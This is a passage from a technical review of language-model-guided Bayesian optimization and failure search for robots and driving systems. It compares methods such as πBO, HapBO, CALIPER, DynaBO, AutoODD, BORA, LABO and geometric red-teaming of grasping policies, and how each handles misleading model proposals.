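The best-known test of language-model warm starts comes from hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training a machine-learning model, and testing each choice requires a training run. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 propose five starting points for each tuning task, as part of a system called LLAMBO. Two standard optimizers then continued from those points. Each search had 25 trials, and the results are averages over ten runs.

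They compared these starts with three kinds of start that use no knowledge of the task. Random sampling draws points independently. A Sobol sequence spreads them evenly by a fixed rule. Latin hypercube sampling cuts each range into equal slices and puts one point in each slice. The measure was normalised regret:

regret after t trials = (best score so far − best known score) / (worst known score − best known score)

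Lower scores are better here, so regret is 0 once the search has matched the best known score.

The language model's starting points gave lower average regret than all three, even when the prompt named only the type of machine-learning model. Adding facts about the dataset lowered regret further, mostly in the first five trials, and the advantage lasted as the search went on. The proposed points were usually less diverse than random ones, because the language model tended to change several settings together.

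Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (November 2025) repeated the work with the open model Llama 3.1 70B in *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*. They kept the five starting points, the 25 trials and the same three baselines, but made five runs per task instead of ten. The model's starting points again led to lower regret than random, Sobol or Latin hypercube starts, especially early on, and regret varied less between runs. Starts proposed from the fullest description of the data did best. The results are shown only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

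The reproduction did not repeat one finding, as its language model's starting points were about as diverse as Latin hypercube samples and more diverse than random ones. Whether proposals bunch together may depend on the model and the prompt, which engineers can easily check before running any rollouts. Two smaller models, Gemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, often returned malformed answers when used to run the whole LLAMBO system.

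Both studies tuned common types of model, and the reproduction used textbook datasets such as iris and breast cancer. Language models have read a great deal about both. Giroux and colleagues checked how much this matters by asking their model, Qwen3.5-122B, to guess the best settings outright. On five families of tuning tasks, the guess achieved 48% to 68% of the possible improvement over an average setting. They then asked the model where to stimulate a rat's motor cortex to move a given muscle, and its guess was worse than the average location. Weights from the model's own knowledge didn't improve the search on that task either. When an expert added one sentence about which electrodes usually work best, the search matched the final result of a search without weights in less than half of its 12 tests.

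Proposals can also help after the search has started. *LLINBO* (2025) compares three searches on standard test functions with six or eight settings. The first starts from random points. The second starts from a language model's points and then ignores the model. The third starts from those same points but keeps taking the model's suggestions after checking them against a Gaussian process. Of the three versions of this third search, two had lower regret throughout than the search that used the model only at the start, and the other did at least as well.

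Hvarfner and colleagues saw something similar. A search that used a good prior only to choose its first test often barely improved on its opening tests, while a search with the fading weights got as much as ten times closer to the optimum. On an image-classification task, the weighted search did better after 4 trials than the ordinary search did after 50. The prior for that task came from published default settings, so it was a good one.

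### Weak and hostile proposals

Hvarfner and colleagues also tried deliberately wrong priors, each with a narrow peak at the worst point of the test function. Over the course of 100 tests, the weighted search recovered to about the same regret as a search that had used the prior only for its first test. A larger β helped more when the prior was good but slowed recovery when it was bad.

The HapBO experiments test poor advice and hostile advice separately. To test poor advice, Giroux and colleagues altered four synthetic functions with 6 to 15 settings so that each altered version had a correlation ρ of about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 with the original. They described the altered version to the language model as an expert's belief, then searched the original. The advice helped less as ρ fell, but even at 0.1 nearly all the methods that used it did better than those that didn't. HapBO had the lowest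 regret at all three levels. The benefit at 0.1 is surprising and may depend on the shapes of these four functions.

Much of the information in the description was lost before the search began. Even when the description had a correlation of 0.9 with the true function, the weights' correlation with the true function averaged only 0.41. For one function, the weight at the true optimum was 0.00. A proposal can therefore be wrong even when the language model receives a good description, because the description is translated badly into numbers.

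Giroux and colleagues tested deliberately misleading advice on 40 hyperparameter-tuning tasks with 16 trials each, putting the peak of the prior at the worst setting in each task. Competing methods that take text received an equally misleading description. HapBO fell behind at first, then recovered better than every competitor except BORA, a method that consults a language model during the search. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading prior can still make HapBO perform worse than an ordinary search when the budget is small.

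The trust level mattered much more when the priors were bad than when they were good. With good priors, every trust level from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the final regret by about 55% compared with an ordinary search. With hostile priors, the regret after 16 trials rose steadily with the trust level. At least on these tasks, engineers could have set the trust level very low and kept almost all the benefit of good priors.

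Their theory points the same way. For expected improvement without noise, the standard upper bound on regret grows by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α(1 − π*))

where π* is the weight at the true optimum. If that weight is zero, the factor is about 1.5 for α = 0.325 and 10 for α = 0.9. If the weight there is 1, the factor is 1, however wrong the prior is elsewhere. Rollouts are often noisy, though, and the corresponding bound for noisy tests (which uses a confidence-bound rule) has an extra term that can keep growing with the number of tests if the trust level stays fixed.

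Giroux and colleagues also compared the routes directly, using the same prior as a weight with a floor, as a fading πBO weight, as the surrogate's mean, or only to choose the first tests. With good priors, the two weights performed equally well. With poor or adversarial priors, the weight with a floor performed better than πBO. It also performed better overall than the mean function, although none of the methods that used the whole prior collapsed when it was wrong.

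### Rules for dropping a bad proposal

A weight with a floor limits the harm from a wrong proposal without requiring a check of whether the proposal is wrong. Other methods try to detect wrong proposals from the test results.

CALIPER does this for searches with two objectives, such as finding molecules that are both soluble and drug-like. One language model plays several experts, each of which predicts both objectives for every candidate and gives a confidence level. For each objective, the software then compares using the predictions with their confidence levels, using them without, and dropping them. Under each option, it subtracts the predictions from the results so far and calculates how probable the remaining differences are under a Gaussian process. If the differences are more probable when the predictions are dropped, CALIPER gives the predictions less influence.

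The predictions influence the search from the start, and the software gradually withdraws that influence as contrary evidence builds up. This order matters when tests are scarce, because a bad prior does harm before there is enough evidence to reject it.

Chen and colleagues stress-tested a simpler part of the system on synthetic functions. This part gives less weight to experts whose predictions have been wrong. The scores below are hypervolumes, which measure success on both objectives together, and higher is better.

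| Advice | Fixed prior | Weights adjusted by results | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful | 0.4791 | **0.4805** | 0.4359 |
| Noisy | 0.4247 | **0.4715** | 0.4359 |
| All misleading | 0.3922 | 0.4262 | **0.4359** |

When all the advice was misleading, adjusting the weights removed nearly four-fifths of the loss that the fixed prior caused, but ignoring the advice would still have been better. Even the fixed prior with misleading advice beat random search, which scored 0.3510.

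On real molecules the differences were smaller. For one dataset, a fixed prior lowered the score from 0.6218 to 0.5743, while CALIPER kept it at 0.6218. For the other two, CALIPER's gains over a search without a prior were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

On the solubility dataset, the language model's confidence tended to be higher where its predictions were further off. Larger models weren't always more accurate, either; for one objective, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made bigger errors than the smaller Qwen3.6-Flash. These results are a reason for caution about any system, including HapBO, that relies partly on the model's self-assessment to decide how much to trust it.

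Giroux and colleagues reimplemented CALIPER from its description, adapted it to a single objective and gave it their own priors. This version performed almost as well as HapBO when the priors were good but much worse when they were hostile. It may not be as good as the original, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one with the original code.

Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, deal with proposals that arrive during a search. Their method, DynaBO, gives each prior its own fading weight and adds the weights together:

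a(x) · Σ πⱼ(x)^(β/(n − nⱼ))

Here nⱼ is the test at which prior j arrived, so an old prior counts for less than a new one. Because the weights are summed, a scenario that only one proposal favours still gets a boost.

Under standard assumptions and with a finite number of priors, the search provably converges to the global optimum with probability one, even if the priors are misleading. Its regret also provably becomes equal to that of an ordinary search in the limit. Neither result gives the number of tests needed to recover from misleading priors, and an engineer with 50 rollouts may run out long before the search recovers.

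For this reason DynaBO also has a rejection rule. It samples scenarios from the proposed region and from the neighbourhood of the best scenario so far, and uses the surrogate to rate how promising each sample is. The search accepts the prior if

average promise of the proposed region − average promise near the best scenario ≥ τ

Fehring and colleagues set τ to −0.15, so a proposed region can look slightly worse than the current best area and still pass. They rate promise with a confidence bound, which raises the scores of uncertain regions, so the rule doesn't automatically reject untested ones. They suggest showing rejections to users as warnings that users can override.

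In experiments with deceptive priors, the rule improved results on every task except a language-modelling one, where it often failed to detect the bad priors. On two other tasks it was too cautious and rejected useful priors. The search recovered from deceptive priors without the rule when the surrogate was a Gaussian process, but it needed the rule when the surrogate was a random forest, another common choice. The theorems do not cover random forests because they assume a Gaussian process.

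### From one optimum to many failures

These results come mainly from hyperparameter tuning and synthetic functions, with a few from molecules, brain stimulation and solar plant design. None of the experiments looked for robot or vehicle failures. The formulas carry over directly, because a search for the lowest safety score is also a search for a minimum. The difference between the routes carries over too, since rollouts can correct a bad starting point, mean or positive weight, but not a hard limit. Many of the budgets were between 12 and 100 tests, which is also realistic for slow robot trials.

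A tuning engineer needs one good setting, but a safety engineer wants to know about every kind of failure. Regret measures only the best result, so a search that finds one crash and then tests 40 slight variations of it can have low regret. Expected improvement can encourage this repetition. If the safety score is the miss distance, a collision scores zero and no later scenario can score lower. But a standard Gaussian process doesn't have that limit, so it may predict negative values near the first collision and keep the search there.

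Engineers can adjust for this by changing the weight. In πBO, the weight is the probability that a scenario is the single worst one. For failure search, a better weight is the probability that its score falls below the threshold ε, which can be high in several separate regions. The πBO experiments provide little evidence about priors with several peaks. One test function has three equally good optima, but Hvarfner and colleagues built each prior around only one of them because some competing methods could not handle several peaks.

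The acquisition function can also penalise similarity to earlier tests. Bayesian red teaming uses such a penalty to find varied prompts that make a language model misbehave, and Martin and colleagues consider the design transferable to physical testing.

DynaBO's rejection rule compares a proposed region with the area around the best result so far, which in failure search is the worst crash. Once the search has found a severe crash, the rule may reject a proposal that points to a milder but different failure. Comparing proposals with the threshold ε instead would suit failure search better.

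It is also unclear how much information a language model has about where a particular controller fails. Its training data includes thousands of pages on learning rates, but probably nothing about the braking logic of a controller that a company finished last month. General knowledge of crashes should help to some extent, but for the details, this case may resemble the rat's cortex more than the tuning tasks.

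A correct proposal can also do harm. Suppose the model points to sudden braking at close range, and the controller does fail there. The results support the proposal, so a method like CALIPER keeps it, and DynaBO's rule gives no grounds to reject it. If the engineers stop testing once they have found failures there, they may miss a different failure to which the proposal gave little or no weight.

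## Who chooses the next test: the language model or the surrogate

In πBO, HapBO and DynaBO, the acquisition function picks every test, and a proposal only changes how it ranks the candidates. Other systems let the language model pick tests, or ask it to predict or judge their results. Engineers using these systems need a rule for when the surrogate's choice replaces the language model's. AutoODD, which Martin and colleagues used to audit an aircraft detector, is at one extreme, because its language model picks about nine tests in ten.

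### How AutoODD divides the choice

The "ODD" in the name stands for operational design domain, the conditions under which a system should work reliably. An expert first writes a list of categories with a few keywords in each. For every test, the language model picks one keyword per category, such as sunset, scattered clouds, open fields, summer and fog. Software turns the keywords into an image, runs the detector on it and reports a pass or a failure. The model uses the results so far to pick the next combination. It also decides when to stop, and then summarises the failures.

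Gaussian processes model where failures occur. They require distances between scenarios, but keywords such as "fog" and "snow" have no obvious distance between them, so a text-embedding model turns the keywords into vectors, with related words close together. Martin and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process for each category, so one models how failures vary with the weather and another how they vary with the background.

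Before each test, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, the software discards the language model's combination and runs the combination w with the largest value of

f(w) · p(w)

Here f(w) is the predicted chance of failure and p(w) is how likely those conditions are in real operation. The factor p(w) matters because the keywords allow unrealistic combinations, such as a thunderstorm under a clear sky. With ε = 0.1, the surrogate picks about one test in ten.

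The paper describes this override inconsistently. In the formula and the method section, the override chooses the test with the highest predicted failure, but in the discussion of the results it chooses the one with the highest uncertainty. If the detector has often failed in fog and nobody has tested snow, the first rule would test more fog and the second would test snow.

Whether the override seeks predicted failures or uncertainty affects one of the paper's main claims, that any ε above zero guarantees coverage of every combination. A rule that seeks predicted failures can keep returning to the same few combinations, so the guarantee makes sense only if the override seeks uncertainty. Even then, it means little in practice. With one override in ten tests, reaching all 1,440 combinations in the aircraft experiment through overrides alone would take 14,400 tests, ten times as many as running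 each combination once.

AutoODD also records only passes and failures. A detector that barely finds the aircraft gets the same result as one that finds it easily so, unlike in the cut-in example, the surrogate can't follow a falling safety score towards a failure.

### Coloured digits: failures with and without a pattern

In the first experiment, Martin and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image dataset, and trained a small neural network to name both digit and colour. Ten digits in ten colours give 100 combinations. They planted failures by leaving some images out of the training data. In one version they removed every 7, in another every cyan digit, and in a third ten randomly chosen digit-colour combinations.

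AutoODD found failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were scattered. The results appear only as curves, but an example shows how much a pattern can help. If ten of 100 digit-colour combinations fail, random testing without repeats finds the first failure after about 9 tests and the last after about 92. Suppose the first failure is a blue 7. Testing a red 7 and a blue 3 shows whether the digit or the colour causes the failure. If it is the digit, testing 7 in the remaining colours finds all ten failures after about 20 tests in total. With scattered gaps, a failure on a blue 7 does not help locate the other nine.

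The surrogate's design adds to the difficulty because it models each attribute separately. A Gaussian process for digits can learn that 7s fail, and one for colours can learn that cyan fails, but neither can represent a failure that affects only brown 4s. The digit process receives a failure for the brown 4 and passes for 4s in other colours, and the colour process receives a failure for the same image and passes for other brown digits. This is a serious limitation for testing robots, which may fail only under a combination of conditions, such as a distant pedestrian in poor light.

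The scattered version may also have had fewer planted failures than intended. A network trained without brown 4s has been trained on 4s in other colours and on other digits in brown, so it may still recognise a brown 4.

The missing colour was the easiest case. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, in which the digits lie closer together than the colours. A failure on 7 also raises the predicted risk for neighbouring digits, while a failure on cyan affects the predictions for other colours less. Rescaling the distances would help, but they would still measure how similar the words are, and two kinds of weather with unrelated names can look almost the same on camera.

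### Aircraft detection: a larger space and generated images

The second experiment tested AirTrack, which looks for other aircraft in pairs of consecutive greyscale video frames. The five categories were time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. GPT-4o generated images from templates based on TartanAviation, a dataset of real flight recordings, and software added aircraft that followed recorded tracks.

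Here the surrogate clearly helped. An override that used it found failures faster than one that picked random combinations, and found many more failures than a version with no override. On the digits, the two overrides had performed about equally well. Martin and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian processes become more valuable as the space grows and past tests get harder to track.

Nobody planted failures in AirTrack, so the number of failing combinations among the 1,440 is unknown, and the curves can't show what share of them the search missed. A failure may also come from a flaw in a generated image, so engineers would have to film real aircraft in the same conditions to find out whether AirTrack misses them.

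AirTrack is a perception module, and nothing in these tests reacts to what it detects. A vehicle controller's failures can depend on exact numbers, such as the 10 m gap in the cut-in example, which keywords like "close" and "far" can't specify.

### When the model may look up the uncertainty itself

One version of AutoODD replaced the override with a function that the language model could call to get the surrogate's uncertainty for any combination it named. The model called this function much more often than once in ten tests, yet this version found failures significantly more slowly than either version with an override. Martin and colleagues say this was probably because the model was inconsistent in which combinations it looked up and could choose one it had already tested.

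Software could prevent both problems by removing past tests and offering a ranked list of the rest. The experiment therefore shows only that this model did worse when it had to decide for itself what to look up and whether to act on the answer, not that language models use surrogates badly in general.

In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026) let a language model control the balance between exploring and exploiting. An acquisition function sets this balance by formula, for example through β in the lower confidence bound. In their system, Llama 3.3 70B first divides a total weight of 1 among four aims: staying close to the best result, trying unexplored regions, spreading the tests out, and learning how the settings affect the score overall. The system then uses a second prompt containing these weights to get the next point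 to test.

Each search had 30 tests. On a robot-pushing task, the two-step method did better than a single prompt that asked for both decisions at once. It came close to expected improvement and a confidence bound, neither of which needs a language model. On a hyperparameter-tuning task, it was competitive and sometimes better.

The language model did badly on the Rosenbrock function, whose minimum lies in a long, narrow valley. The right strategy there is to keep taking small steps along the valley, as the standard acquisition functions did, but the language model treated slow progress as stagnation and moved weight towards exploration. A search for a narrow region of failures could go wrong in the same way if the model abandons the region while the safety score is still falling slowly. Newer models may be better at this, but on these three tasks there was little to gain from replacing the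 formula.

### BORA: asking the model when the search stalls

*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) also responds to stagnation, but uses a fixed rule to detect it. BORA is designed for laboratory experiments that aim to maximise a score. A language model proposes the first five tests, and then an ordinary Bayesian search takes over. The search consults the language model again only after m steps in a row without an improvement of at least 5% in the best score.

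In BORA, the language model's permitted actions depend on the surrogate's uncertainty. BORA averages this uncertainty over 5,000 fixed points and compares the average with the largest uncertainty seen at any of them so far.

| Average uncertainty | What happens after a stall |
|---|---|
| Above 50% of the largest | The language model proposes its own tests |
| From 30% to 50% | The language model picks two tests from five that the acquisition function ranks highly |
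| Below 30% | The ordinary search continues |

The middle option gives the language model a shortlist, whereas in AutoODD the model had to decide which scenarios to look up.

The length of stall that BORA tolerates, m, depends on the model's record. If one of the model's tests beats the best score so far, that consultation scores 1. Otherwise it scores

1 / (1 + e^(−r/|best|))

where r is the model's best result minus the previous best, so r is zero or negative and the score is at most 0.5. The trust level T is the average of the last three scores, with a starting entry of 0.9. After each consultation, BORA shortens m by 15 times the rise in T, rounded down, or lengthens it if T has fallen.

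In a problem with six settings, for example, the wait m starts at 5 steps. If the best score so far is 8 and the model's first suggestions reach only 6, that consultation scores 0.44, T falls from 0.9 to 0.67, and m rises to 9. If the next suggestions set a new record, T rises to 0.78 and m falls to 8. The failure lengthens the wait by four steps and the success shortens it by only one, partly because T starts at an optimistic value and has more room to fall than to rise.

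Cissé and colleagues tested BORA with GPT-4o-mini on two mathematical functions and four simulated or recorded tasks, including solar panels, a hydrogen-producing catalyst and a ball-throwing game. They compared it with two methods, HypBO and ColaBO, that fix an expert's beliefs before the search starts. For most tasks, GPT-4o-mini wrote those beliefs. BORA had significantly lower total regret than HypBO (p = 0.02). It also beat ColaBO on five of the six tasks, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). A search that used only the language model, tested on two tasks, started well but finished behind BORA.

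Part of the advantage comes from the test functions. On mathematical problems, the model tended to suggest central points, edges and round numbers. One function has its optimum where every setting equals 1, and BORA nearly always solved it with its opening tests. A controller fault is unlikely to occur at such easily guessed settings.

BORA's rule for detecting a stall also needs changing before engineers can use it to search for collisions. The rule counts a step as stalled only if the new best score is strictly below what a 5% improvement would reach. Suppose the score is the negative of the miss distance, so a collision scores 0 and every miss scores below 0. After the first collision, the best score is 0, and a 5% improvement on 0 is still 0, so no later step counts as stalled. If the rule is applied literally, the search never consults the language model again, even if it keeps repeating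 the same crash. A score that distinguishes between crashes, such as impact speed, would avoid this.

### LABO: when a prediction can stand in for a test

BORA runs every test that its language model suggests, but LABO uses some of the model's predictions in place of tests. In the cut-in example, the language model might predict that the cars will stay 6 m apart at a gap of 30 m, and the search would use that number without a rollout. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) developed *LABO* for chemistry and materials science, where a prediction costs far less than an experiment.

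Their surrogate has two parts:

f(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x)

Here f_L(x) is what the language model predicts for scenario x, ρ is a scaling factor, and δ(x) is the remaining error. One Gaussian process learns f_L from the model's predictions. Another learns δ from the scenarios that have both a prediction and a real result. Each has its own uncertainty, and LABO calculates how much of the total comes from δ:

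share = σ_δ² / (ρ²σ_L² + σ_δ²)

A high share means that the surrogate can roughly predict the language model's output but not the error in that output. Querying the language model again can't help much in that case, so LABO runs a real experiment if the share is above a threshold τ, which Chen, Yuan and colleagues set to 0.75. Otherwise it adds only the language model's prediction to the data. The table applies the rule to four invented cut-in scenarios, with ρ = 1 and uncertainties in metres.

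| Scenario | σ_L | σ_δ | Total σ | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near past rollouts | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.28 | Use prediction |
| Near past predictions only | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.78 | Run rollout |
| Far from both | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0.50 | Use prediction |
| Very near both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | Run rollout |

In the last two rows, the most uncertain scenario gets a prediction and the least uncertain gets a rollout. This looks backwards, and it happens because the rule depends only on the share, not the total. The first case tends to correct itself. If the prediction reduces σ_L from 4 to 2, the share rises to 0.8, and LABO will run a rollout if the acquisition function picks that scenario again. The second case matters only if the acquisition function picks a scenario with almost nothing left to learn.

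Chen, Yuan and colleagues began each search with three real experiments and 50 predictions from Intern S1, a language model trained on scientific text. On six tasks, LABO used the same number of real experiments as an ordinary search and three other methods that use language models, and found better results. It also did better than an ordinary search that began from the same three experiments, so good starting points don't explain the whole gain. Replacing the model's predictions with random numbers made LABO slower and its final result worse.

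They also varied the threshold. These are the results for a task with 14 settings, designing a porous material that separates xenon from krypton.

| τ | Predictions per real experiment | Iterations to reach 90% of the best value | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 10.78 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 11.23 |
| 0.85 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 11.17 |

Relying on more predictions sped up the early search. The final results for 0.75 and 0.85 differed by less than the variation between runs, so neither can be called better.

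In failure search, the serious mistake is predicting that a scenario is safe when it fails. Suppose the language model's predictions for the cut-in are accurate at gaps of 5 m and 20 m. With a length scale of 10 m, the surrogate then has little uncertainty about the model's error at 10 m. LABO may accept a prediction that the car is safe there, and the search misses the braking fault. Engineers who use such a system should not count predicted scenarios as passed tests.

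### When the language model judges the result

In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a surrogate choose the tests and have an expert, either a human or a language model, judge the results. The expert scores each rollout separately for every type of failure on a list. This helps when engineers can recognise a failure but can't write a formula for it.

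The experiments covered three systems. The first was a robot arm that used a controller trained in simulation to push a T-shaped block to a target, a task called Push-T. The second was YOLO, an object detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. The settings included the cars' braking distances and the position of the sun, and the failures came from poor light, large distance or both. GPT-3.5 judged these tests from lists of objects and captions, without seeing the images. The third was an emergency braking system facing a pedestrian and a cyclist who could be hidden behind a parked car.

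A Gaussian process learns from the expert's scores, and the acquisition function favours tests that would extend coverage of both the settings and failure severity. This makes the search less likely to test slight variations of one failure. On the simulated Push-T task, a standard confidence-bound search clustered its tests around one failure, while the coverage-based search spread them along the edge of the failing region.

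The initial list for the real arm had two types of failure, one caused by joint limits and the other by gaps in the training data. The tests revealed a third, in which the arm left its workspace. Parashar, Zhang and colleagues added it to the list and retrained the controller with better demonstrations, which fixed the failure they had found. A judge that could only score the two original types could not have recorded the third.

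Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure the trade-off between coverage and finding failures in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, a follow-up that does not use a language model. Coverage here is a measure of how far apart the failures are. They use a stand-in that is easier to run, such as a simulator, to help predict failures of the real system. In one experiment, they looked for perception errors in KITTI, a set of real driving images, with computer-generated copies as the stand-in.

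| Rule for choosing tests | Share of tests that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Predicted risk and coverage | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Predicted risk only | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Ignoring coverage produced the most failures, but those failures were much more alike. How much weight to give coverage depends on whether engineers want many examples of one fault or a list of different faults.

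On a four-legged robot with a budget of 30 tests, the combined rule found failures in 60% of tests, compared with 50% for a method based on a Gaussian process. The combined rule found the most severe failures in 20% of tests, and the Gaussian-process method found none, though these are averages over only two runs. In a driving task with 170 tests and 384 numbers describing each scenario, the Gaussian-process method did worse, and Parashar, Luo and colleagues used a neural network as the surrogate instead.

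Using a language model as the judge carries a different risk from using it to propose tests. Rollouts can correct a bad proposal, but the judge's score serves as the rollout's result, so the surrogate is trained on any mistake in it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of how robots can use unreliable language models, discusses a study of such mistakes in which Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to check plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones.

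A test judge with the same bias would record most failures as passes. The surrogate would then predict that the failing region is safe, and the search would move away from it. GPT-4 is an old model and checking plans is a different task, but engineers can measure the same two error rates for their own judge by scoring a sample of rollouts by hand. The sample has to include rollouts that the judge passed, because any missed failures would be among them.

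### Adjusting reliance to the model's record

Samani and Atkeson argue that a system should adjust how much it relies on a language model as evidence about the model's performance accumulates, as engineers have long done with noisy sensors. They treat BORA as varying when it queries the model, and LABO as varying when it checks the model's answer. CALIPER varies the weight given to the answer, withdrawing a model's predictions when results contradict them. πBO also reduces a proposal's influence over time, but on a fixed schedule that ignores whether the proposal was good. AutoODD likewise keeps ε at its initial value regardless of how well the model's choices turn out.

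The review compares these rules with a fuller one from decision theory. Under that rule, a system would ask the model when the expected improvement in later decisions justifies the resources used to ask. It would check an answer when acting on a wrong one would be worse than running the check, allowing for errors in the check itself. Both BORA and LABO use simpler rules. In failure search, acting on a wrong answer is often much worse than running a rollout, which is a reason to check far more often than in chemistry.

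Keeping a fair record is hard because a system has outcomes only for the suggestions it uses or checks. If it stops querying a model that did badly early on, it has no data on whether the model would do better later. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to test a random sample of suggestions from every source. AutoODD's random override does this for the surrogate by guaranteeing it some tests, however confident the language model is.

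With few rollouts, though, such a sample provides very little information. If ε is 0.1 and the budget is 50 tests, the surrogate picks about five. Even if one in five of its choices leads to a failure on average, there is a 33% chance that none of those five does. An engineer who lowered ε after seeing no failures would often be reacting to bad luck.

A language model's track record applies only to the conditions in which the system collected it. BORA consults its language model mainly when the search has stalled, so its trust score measures how the model does on hard cases and may underrate it elsewhere. A new version of the language model or of the controller under test can make the old record misleading. Averages can also hide rare, large errors. A model whose predicted miss distances are usually within half a metre of the true value could still predict 8 m for a scenario that ends in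 a crash.

Samani and Atkeson suggest collecting some of the evidence before deployment, on inputs similar to those the system will receive in use. For failure search, engineers could test the language model's proposals on an earlier version of the controller in a fast simulator, where they can run thousands of rollouts, and use the results to set ε, τ or the trust level before the slow tests begin.

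## Refining proposals by evolutionary and population search

Many systems refine a language model's proposals without a surrogate. They run a batch of scenarios, keep those in which the robot did worst, vary them, and run the new versions. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and noted that engineers commonly use search algorithms to look for dangerous traffic scenarios.

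A standard Gaussian process needs the same list of settings for every scenario, but a language model's proposals often differ in their settings. For example, a scene with three cars and a pedestrian has settings that a scene with two cars lacks. A population search needs only a way to change a scene and a score for the result. It can also handle more settings than a standard Gaussian process, whose limit Ramezani and colleagues put at about ten. Keeping the number of tests low also matters less in a simulator that runs dozens of robots at once than it does on hardware.

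### From one generation to the next

In the cut-in example, suppose engineers test four gaps at a time, keep the two with the lowest scores, and make two random changes to each. The numbers are again invented.

| Generation | Gaps tested | Closest distance | Gaps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 20, 35, 50 m | 2.0, 7.0, 8.9, 9.0 m | 5 m, 20 m |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16, 25 m | 1.1, **0.8**, 4.5, 7.8 m | 8 m, 11 m |

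The population search found a failure at 11 m in its second generation, after eight tests. The surrogate search needed only four, though it chose from ten gaps. Part of the difference is that the surrogate search used its safe results to predict scores elsewhere, while the population search used the results at 35 m and 50 m only to discard those gaps, then ran two more tests near 20 m.

In an evolutionary algorithm, mutation changes one scenario at random, and crossover combines two, for example by taking the gap from one and the braking strength from the other. Other population searches fit a probability distribution to the best scenarios and draw the next batch from it. ChatScene does a simple version of this when it narrows its ranges. CMA-ES is more sophisticated. It uses a normal distribution and adjusts its centre, width and shape after each generation, so it can learn that two settings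 should change together.

### Geometric Red-Teaming: where to deform an object

A robot that can pick up a screwdriver may drop one with a slightly different handle. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for shapes that cause such failures. The system moves a few "handle points" on an object's surface, holds other points fixed, and bends the surface smoothly in between. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), picks the handle points. A population search then finds how far and in which direction to move each one.

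GPT-4o receives four views of the object, marked with up to 25 numbered points, and each point's coordinates. It proposes groups of points and describes what moving them would do. For a bowl, it suggested one group to widen or narrow the rim, another to change the side profile, and a third to change the depth. In response to a second prompt, it ranks the groups, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how well they would expose weaknesses in a grasping policy. The search uses only the top group.

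The search cannot go beyond this choice, so if the policy's weakness lies in the rim and the model picks the side, the search will miss it. But the choice also makes the search much smaller. The side-profile group has four points that can each move in three directions, which gives 12 numbers to tune, compared with 60 for all 20 of the bowl's numbered points.

Each round tests ten shapes. The search changes a random half of each shape's handle points, runs the policy, and builds the next ten shapes from the ones with the lowest success rates. It stops after ten rounds. For grasping, every shape gets 64 attempts from different starting positions, so one object takes 6,400 simulated grasps. A search takes half an hour to four hours on a graphics card, but 6,400 grasps on a real arm would take 107 hours at one attempt a minute. Most of the surrogate searches described earlier used fewer than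 200 tests. Goel and colleagues did not test a surrogate-based search on the same task, so the number of grasps it might have saved is unknown.

### What the model's choice adds

Goel and colleagues tested a grasping policy called Contact-GraspNet on 22 household objects. To separate GPT-4o's contribution from the optimizer's, they replaced GPT-4o's choice with a random choice from the same candidate points, and replaced the population search with unguided random changes. The table shows the average fall in success rate relative to the undeformed object.

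| Handle points | Unguided changes | Population search |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 65.1% | **76.3%** |

GPT-4o's choice of points adds nearly eight percentage points to the fall in success rate when combined with the population search, but less than two with unguided changes. So picking the right part of the object helps mainly when an optimizer then works out the deformation. Letting the search move every candidate point lowered the success rate by 71.4% and distorted the objects much more. With GPT-4o's points, halving the success rate took an average of 7.3 rounds instead of 9.0, which saves about 1,000 simulated grasps per object.

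The measured drops are probably larger than the real ones. Each one comes from the worst of about 100 shapes, and 64 attempts give only a rough success rate. If the policy succeeded half the time on all 100 shapes, the lowest measured rate would still be about 34% on average. This bias affects all four versions, so it doesn't explain the gaps between them. But the results table gives no measure of spread, and a gap of eight points across 22 objects could be partly due to chance.

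Random points are also a weak baseline. Goel and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a person who picked the points by hand, again measuring the relative drop in success.

| Task | GPT-4o's points | Hand-picked points |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | **76.3%** | 63.4% |
| Inserting a plug, controller without shape data | 67.4% | **74.0%** |
| Inserting a plug, controller with shape data | **77.7%** | 71.7% |
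| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | **98.9%** |

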